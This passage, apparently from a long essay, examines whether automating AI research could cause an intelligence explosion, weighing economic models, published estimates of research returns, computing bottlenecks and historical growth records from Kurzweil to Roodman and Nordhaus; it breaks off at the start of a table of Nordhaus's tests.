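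When $r = 2$, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 1.7 years. When $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. AI does all the research in every column, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

Ord uses the letter $r$ for a different quantity, the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Like the $r$ used here, it exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, but it would be 1.5 in the first column, so his values can't be compared with the ones here. He points out that the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work grows but the AI's intelligence does not. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI could also do research that makes it smarter.

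Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting only the total amount of research labour. If that were all that mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is just as hard to believe that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

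### Intelligence and the ability to design it

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a chain of AI systems in which each one designs the next. His central assumption is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer is then also 10% better at designing, so it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After fifty such steps, intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold.

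Chalmers supported this assumption with the example of Alan Turing, who was not many times more able than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Small differences in design ability therefore seem to produce large differences in what people design. Chalmers recognised that returns might diminish instead. If the successive gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total rise in intelligence would never exceed about 21%.

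David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputed these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that observations from a narrow range of abilities cannot support a claim about many generations of machines. He also thought the available evidence points the other way. Good ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts is held back by the part that improves least, and hardware will meet physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess programs' ratings.

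Some of these objections are weaker than they look. If ideas get harder to find, $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion only requires $\beta$ to be below $\lambda$. In the column with $r = 2$, growth accelerates even though research productivity keeps falling. Physical limits matter only when the loop gets near them, and capability might rise a thousandfold before then. Capability might also stop rising much earlier. Ord lists several ceilings below the limits of physics, including what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do, and what models can learn from the available training data.

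The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. As Ord notes, the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one. The same problem undermines Chalmers's assumption, because "10% more intelligent" means nothing until someone chooses a scale. This is one reason economists prefer to measure efficiency, which has natural units.

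Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer, and most of the recent economic work is about it.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks what return a mind gets from reinvesting its cognitive work in its own improvement. It treats this as an open empirical question and looks for evidence in evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors acquired the difference within a few million years, a short time for evolution. Successive steps did not take exponentially longer or need exponentially more brain tissue. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that returns to better brains were not falling steeply over that range. The evidence is indirect at best, because natural selection does not get better at its work as brains improve, so there was no loop of the kind Good described. Much of what humans achieve also comes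 from inherited culture.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers cannot observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately, but they can estimate their ratio, $r$, from two growth rates. If capability grows steadily, the growth of research input must offset the growing difficulty of discoveries, so $r$ equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two rates on a logarithmic scale gives an $r$ of 1.07.

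He also collected earlier estimates, including those from Ege Erdil and colleagues' work on computer chess (2024) and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which compared several fields. Two more come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

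| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

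Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it, so the data are not yet enough to determine whether progress would accelerate explosively or slow down.

Some of these figures may also be too high because they count only staff as a research input. Laboratories hired more researchers in these years and bought far more computing power for experiments, so counting only staff attributes to them some progress that the extra computers made possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both inputs. Staff and experimental computing each roughly tripled per year, as did the efficiency of algorithms, which gives an $r$ of 1.

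A related problem is that many past improvements in algorithms paid off mainly for very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if laboratories stopped adding hardware, software progress would soon stop improving capability. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful interpretation. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have ever more hardware, and would have looked for other kinds if hardware had been fixed.

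Even people who take the idea seriously are only moderately confident in it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives, as a guess, a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

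### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If hardware is fixed, a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How serious this is depends on how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The two inputs replace each other easily if $\sigma$ is above 1, but if it is below 1 they are complements, and plenty of one is little help without the other.

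Suppose thinking $T$ and computing $C$ have equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$. Research input is then

$$R = \frac{2}{1/T + 1/C}.$$

When $T$ and $C$ are both 1, $R$ is 1. If $T$ grows without limit while $C$ stays at 1, $1/T$ approaches 0 and $R$ approaches 2, so unlimited thinking only doubles research input. The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Thinking, with computing fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
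|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The columns differ little when thinking increases only modestly, so we may not learn much about what an explosion would look like from small experiments with slightly better AI assistants.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the usual condition holds and $r$ only has to exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as technology advances. But if discoveries did get easier, a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

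At $\sigma = 1$, the loop needs $r$ to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this middle case for technology in general and suggests a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American research spending. The threshold for $r$ is then 1.43, which is higher than most of the central estimates. AI companies spend a much larger share of their money on computers. Researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and with a weight of one third $r$ would have to exceed 3.

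Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers are substitutes. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above the level needed for an explosion.

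The same data support the opposite conclusion if one assumption changes. Research may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, and these experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and no amount of extra thinking would help without more experiments.

The data are also limited. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees. The authors had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. A constant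 error in the ratio would not bias the result, but nobody knows whether the ratio was constant.

Optimists reply that experiments can come to need less compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers might keep speeding them up. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve. But if they must test ideas at the full size of the latest model, better algorithms improve the experiments and the latest model equally, and the number of tests they can run on fixed hardware stays the same.

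The question remained open in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that a laboratory could settle more of the question by giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing. Because that would be expensive, the paper also proposes asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

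### Research that AI only partly automates

We have assumed so far that AI does all the research. For some time it is likely to do only part of it, and economists' models often show that partial automation makes growth faster without making it explode.

Research consists of many tasks, most of which depend on one another. Suppose AI does half the tasks at unlimited speed, people do the rest, and the tasks are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Researchers move from the automated half to the remaining half, which doubles the effort on each task there. Total research input rises only fourfold, because the remaining human tasks limit it. If AI automates 90% of the tasks, the limit is a hundred times the original level, and at 99% it is ten thousand times. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises research input far more than automating the first half.

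Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out this problem for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As automated tasks get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money and effort on tasks that machines cannot do, which is known as the Baumol effect. These slower tasks then determine how fast the economy grows. If engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can be fast but still only exponential. An explosion in growth requires full or nearly full automation.

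In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks weak links. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The risks may come sooner, though, because one superhuman skill, such as hacking, can break a chain at a single link.

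With Christopher Tonetti, Jones tested this view against American economic history. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. The March 2026 draft of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimates that within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps growth because it replaces slowly improving workers with quickly improving machines. It did not cause explosive growth over the same decades because the other tasks held growth back.

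Forecasts from this model vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from one version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in the fastest scenario the economy is growing by 13% a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. The disagreement is about how quickly the weak links disappear, and the history of slower machines may be a poor guide to that.

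Partial automation can produce an explosion if it spreads fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but the share shrinks as AI improves. He derives two necessary conditions for an explosion. AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work does not limit overall progress. It also has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise a fixed supply of computing would be spread across more and more tasks.

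Tadepalli's figure for new tasks is 3.45, and an explosion requires more than 1. His figure for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. When he varied all his inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the bottleneck described above could still stop a loop that meets both conditions.

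*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also allows hardware to change. It adds a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research, and it lets progress in one field help others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Of all the models here, this one is the most favourable to premise 2. It is also the most exposed to failures of premise 3, because the loop depends on selling products to fund research and building factories to make chips.

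### Whether the loop can sustain itself now

Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback is today. They were looking for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if laboratories added no staff or hardware. To find out, they multiplied three quantities:

- The return to research, $r$, which they set at 1.
- The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They had almost no direct evidence for this.
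- The response of capability to more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests.

The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown quantity has to exceed about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's researchers by that much.

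For comparison, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Capability had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI coding tools seemed to bring little benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper says the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure could be even lower. It concludes that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but appeared to be getting stronger.

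That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also lists an estimate of ten times. Using ten and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. On the other hand, laboratories have recently put far more computing into AI research assistants. If research input is growing faster than the paper assumes, $r$ is lower and the threshold higher. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come during the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point over those points.

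Two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They did not find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration might also start and then stop. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and leave the high ones to people. Its picking rate in the first hour would then greatly overstate its rate for the rest of the day.

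The feedback could be strong but limited to a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills needed to improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Explosive progress in those skills might leave AI little better at running a clinic or a construction site, and premise 3 would then fail for most of the economy.

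### Copying cost and cycle length

AI's two advantages over the other triggers, cheap copying and short improvement cycles, also affect how the feedback behaves.

Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes its generation time. Suppose each cycle makes a system 10% better. If a cycle takes a month, capability triples in a year. If it takes 25 years, as it might with embryo selection, capability grows only 0.4% a year. Chalmers's assumption about proportional gains doesn't specify how long each step takes, so his chain of designers could improve at either rate.

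Ord also proves that growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless the cycles shrink towards zero. In the worked example with $r = 2$, capability is 64 times its starting level after six doublings, or about 18 months, and the next doubling should take three weeks. If no cycle can be shorter than a month and each brings at most one doubling, the doubling times stop shrinking and capability no longer reaches infinity by a finite date. But it can still grow up to about 4,000-fold a year, which is more than enough for the rate-of-change argument.

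AI's feedback loops run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that improving the tools and instructions around a model takes seconds, designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly because they change only a small part of the system. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which are slower loops. The loops most likely to keep going may therefore also give people the most time to adapt.

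Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copying researchers also has limits. Two teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today would double its productivity in ten minutes. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because identical minds have similar blind spots.

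AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large jump when machines take over research from humans, followed by a new limit. Capability can then keep accelerating only if methods of dividing up research also improve quickly, and nobody has measured how quickly they do. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

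The table compares the triggers on both properties. Apart from Ord's figures for software, the entries are rough judgements based on how each technology would work.

| Trigger | Cost of copying an improvement | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | The computing power to run another copy | Seconds to months |
| Brain emulation | The same, once one scan works | Unknown, possibly short if engineers can edit the copy |
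| Networks of people and computers | Low for the software, but people still have to learn to use it | Months to years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | A device and an operation for each user | Years, with testing on patients |
| Biological enhancement | Another person to raise and educate | About 25 years if it works through new births |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Very low, if machines can copy themselves | Depends on whoever designs the next machine |

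Emulation comes closest to AI, but copies of a single scanned researcher would be a good example of Trammell's hundred Einsteins. Biological enhancement would have much shorter cycles if drugs or gene therapies could improve adult minds within months. Slow triggers could also speed up AI research. An interface that made AI researchers 20% more productive would raise $R$ in the software equation, but the benefit would shrink as machines took over the researchers' work.

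## Historical records of acceleration

In theory, research that speeds up further research can either accelerate explosively or fade, depending on quantities nobody has measured well. Many people who expect a singularity therefore extrapolate from history, citing long periods of acceleration in milestones, the price of computing, world population and world output. But American productivity growth slowed after about 1970, even as computers improved enormously.

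### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the products of the one before. DNA made brains possible, brains made tools possible, and people use today's tools to design tomorrow's. He also argued that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which makes it improve even faster.

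He estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift", at which people replace one basic technical approach with another, was doubling every ten years. At twice the rate of 2000, the first decade of this century would bring 20 years' worth of progress, the second would bring 40, and the whole century would bring about 20,000. On the same scale, the twentieth century brought only about 20. By this estimate, people should have seen as much progress between 2000 and 2014 as in the entire twentieth century, and as much again by 2021. That is hard to believe, given that the twentieth century produced antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power and the computer, but nobody can strictly refute it because progress has no agreed unit.

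Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart that plots how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

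An obvious objection is that he chose the milestones. The whole class of mammals is one point on the chart, and so is the personal computer. A biologist might have split the mammals into several milestones and left out the computer.

People also remember recent events better. Suppose someone lists three important events from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the origin of life. The gaps between events then grow about tenfold from each period to the one before it, and the points fall near a straight line whether or not the world has accelerated. A Roman who listed events this way could have drawn much the same line, ending in his own lifetime.

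The form of the chart also contributes to the apparent acceleration. The time between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Because the milestones' ages range from decades to billions of years, the points have to rise with age unless some old events come in tight clusters. The chart does contain some information, since a complete record of events at a steady pace would produce a flat band. But it can't show whether events became more frequent or older events are recorded less completely.

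Even taken at face value, the line doesn't show the rate doubling every ten years. The gaps halve whenever the distance to the present halves, so the rate doubled only once between 1,000 and 500 years ago. A rate that doubled every decade would have grown about $10^{30}$-fold over the last thousand years. Kurzweil wrote only that the rate was doubling every decade "right now", so his projection for the rest of this century needs a separate argument.

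Kurzweil answered the charge of picking milestones by combining fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The plotted points formed a thicker line with the same slope. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, then grouped the entries into 28 "canonical milestones", which showed the same pattern. This answers the objection that the line reflects one man's taste, but not the objection that recent events are better remembered, because all the compilers lived at about the same time and knew more about recent centuries than about remote ones. Two of the fifteen lists were also Modis's own.

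Modis expects growth to follow an S-curve. In a 2021 article, he wrote that the exponential trend predicted about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, and he found none. His count depends on judgement as much as Kurzweil's does, and it may take decades to recognise a milestone. He also wrote before AI chatbots became widely used, and counting them would bring the tally to one out of five or a little more.

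Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, argued that innovation had peaked long ago. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he counted important innovations listed in a history of science and technology and divided the count by world population. The rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per head peaked in 1915. These figures measure innovation per person, so total innovation each year could have kept rising as the population grew. Patent counts also depend on the law and on what companies think is worth patenting.

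### Moore's law and the machines before it

Kurzweil's evidence on computing is much stronger, because people can measure calculations per second per dollar. Moore's law describes integrated circuits, but he extended the trend back to about 1900 through four earlier kinds of machine, based on electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each kind improved along an S-curve, and engineers switched to the next when it approached its limits. The combined curve kept rising, and its growth rate rose too.

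The economist William Nordhaus is sceptical about a singularity, but his figures support this part of the case. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, roughly halving each year. Single chips may have improved more slowly towards the end of that period, but better software and parallel processors seem to have made up for it. The energy needed for each operation fell about ten-trillion-fold between ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and a modern desktop machine.

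An S-curve looks like an exponential at first. When a quantity on an S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on. Five successful technologies in a row suggest that engineers are good at finding a successor, but don't guarantee that they will find a sixth.

Cheap computing is also a poor guide to when other technologies will arrive. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. No such drug reached patients in that time.

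### The population curve that was due to reach infinity

World population gives a cleaner test, because somebody published a formula and people kept counting. Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors based their 1960 hyperbola on 24 estimates of past population. With $t$ for the year,

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. For 1960, the denominator is 66.87 raised to the power 0.99, which is about 64, so the formula gives 2.8 billion people. Here are the formula's results for some later years, with rounded United Nations estimates for comparison.

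| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

For more than thirty years the actual population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby lists a 1987 piece in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", among the later checks of the formula. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the critical date.

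By 1990 the law behind the curve had already failed. Actual population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. Actual growth dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, when both were just under 2%. But the population was already above the curve, and it stayed there for another twenty years. Anyone who checked only the number of people in 1990 would have thought the model was working well.

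Von Foerster chose a hyperbola because he thought people could cooperate against nature, so that a larger population would grow faster. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that exponential growth doesn't require people to interact. If two separate groups each grow by 2% a year, so does their total. For growth to speed up as numbers rise, people have to help each other, for instance by copying each other's inventions.

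That may well have been true for most of history, when better techniques fed more children, but it stopped being true when richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a limit on resources. But birth rates fell furthest in rich countries, which had the most food, so a shortage of resources is a poor explanation for this slowdown.

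TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. He did not expect the population to become infinite.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, an economist, gave the hyperbola a firmer basis in 1993. He assumed that each person has some small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises to whatever level the available technology can feed, which keeps income per person near subsistence. Population then grows at the same pace as the capacity to feed it, and with $P$ for population and $c$ for a constant,

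$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = cP.$$

Population growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. Kremer tested whether larger populations grew faster, using population estimates that went back a million years. Roodman reports that in one version of the test, with data up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, compared with a power of 1 for simple proportionality.

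Kremer's other test is more convincing because it compares places instead of fitting one curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa and from each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster. When Europeans arrived many thousands of years later, the regions' levels of technology roughly matched their order by size, with Eurasia and Africa first, the Americas second, Australia third and Tasmania fourth. But there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

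Kremer's account would eventually fail, because once higher income no longer leads to more children, growth in technology stops increasing the number of inventors. He adjusted his model to allow for this. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of Roodman's work, argued that models of early growth normally stop working at some point and that this shouldn't be very surprising.

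### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

World output seems a better measure than population for recent centuries, because people have become richer as well as more numerous. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong compiled.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
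| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling time of world economic output shortened for most of two thousand years and has lengthened since 1975. Nobody recorded ancient output, so DeLong estimated it largely from population. The two series therefore tend to agree by construction, and the early output figures add little to the population evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth separated by jumps, rather than as a smooth curve. His later essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes the first two periods. The number of hunters and gatherers grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, doubling about every quarter of a million years. The number of farmers then doubled about every 900 years. The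 industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years.

Four exponentials added together matched Hanson's data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The smaller error is less impressive because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and mainly smoothed the transition to industry. He preferred a version with three exponentials and adjustable transitions between them, which had an error of 1.7%.

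He then wrote, in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, that if another jump sped up growth by the same factors as before, 60 to 250 times, the world economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits the preferred version of his model, in which industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years and the present economy is still partway through the transition.

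These forecasts rest on two jumps, which are too few to establish the usual size or timing of jumps. When Hanson used the earlier periods to estimate the date of the next jump, his preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when he wrote. His other model gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. In a later version, Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps affects how to interpret current statistics. If it accelerates smoothly, fifty years without acceleration are evidence against a singularity. If it accelerates in jumps, people would see the same fifty years without acceleration whether or not another jump was coming.

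### Roodman's statistical model

Most of these studies fitted a curve without properly accounting for chance. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a forum post about growth before modern times, explains why that is a problem. The comment, apparently by Roodman, points out that if a model defines output as some curve plus an unexplained error, every curve fits, even the outline of a city skyline, because the error can make up any difference between the curve and the data.

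Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead built a model in which chance acts at every moment. In his model, an epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that follows from it. The model generates many possible histories and gives each outcome a probability. The growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to a power $B$. Growth is exponential if $B = 0$, and any $B$ above zero produces a singularity if nothing interferes.

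Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical record fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The median predicted year for output to become infinite was 2047, and the probability that it never does was around $10^{-69}$. That probability assumes the model is correct, so it is very little evidence about whether the model is correct.

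Other choices of data moved the median date to 2041 or 2060, and using population alone moved it to 2175. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE, so the model fails for that series.

David Roodman's model predicts a later explosion when newer data are added. The median date was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. The explosion stayed about thirty years away because growth was slower than the model predicted. The model's predictions have been too high since 1960, and by a growing margin. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that yearly growth will reach 30% by 2043. World growth has recently been about 3%.

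Like other modellers, Roodman did not take infinity literally. He suggested that the model might fail because it leaves out the delay before investment pays off, or the limits of natural resources. In a related simulation, he made economic activity use up resources that slowly renew themselves. The economy took off as before, though about a thousand years earlier, and then collapsed to zero as the resources ran out. The two histories look much alike until the collapse, so a good fit to the past is compatible with very different endings. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

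### Productivity and the cost of ideas

The recent slowdown looks worse in productivity statistics. Economists use total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by extra labour and capital, as a rough measure of technological progress. Nordhaus plotted it by decade for the United States from 1890 to 2014. It rose to a peak in the 1950s and has been much lower since 1970, at about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014.

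Robert Gordon, an economist who compiled one of the series Nordhaus used, explained this in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed almost every part of daily life, and a country can make that change only once. Computers and the internet mostly changed communication, entertainment and office work. His account explains well why growth was so fast before 1970, but it is less useful as a forecast because it can't rule out another invention with effects as broad as electricity's.

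*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, estimates that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kurzweil's smooth curve therefore partly reflects rapidly growing research effort. If companies had kept their research staff constant, growth would probably have slowed long ago.

This finding doesn't settle premise 2, however, because $r$ can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Eighteen times as many researchers over about four decades means growth of about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the growth in density by the growth in researchers gives an $r$ of about 5, well above the 1 that a fully automated research loop would need for an explosion. For the American economy as a whole, Roodman reports that Bloom and his co-authors put $\beta$,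 the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 3.1, which implies an $r$ of about 0.3, too low for an explosion.

Nordhaus also looked for early signs of a singularity in the American economy. As with the computing bottleneck, the outcome in his model depends on how easily one input can replace another, but across the whole economy. Growth takes off only if firms can easily replace workers and other slowly improving inputs with information technology, which then accounts for a growing share of production. He set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20% a year.

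One of Nordhaus's seven tests concerns consumers, who could speed up growth by shifting their spending to the fastest-improving products. Using 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found that consumers had instead shifted slightly toward slower-improving products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The other six tests concern production.

| What a coming singularity should show | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
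|---|---|---|
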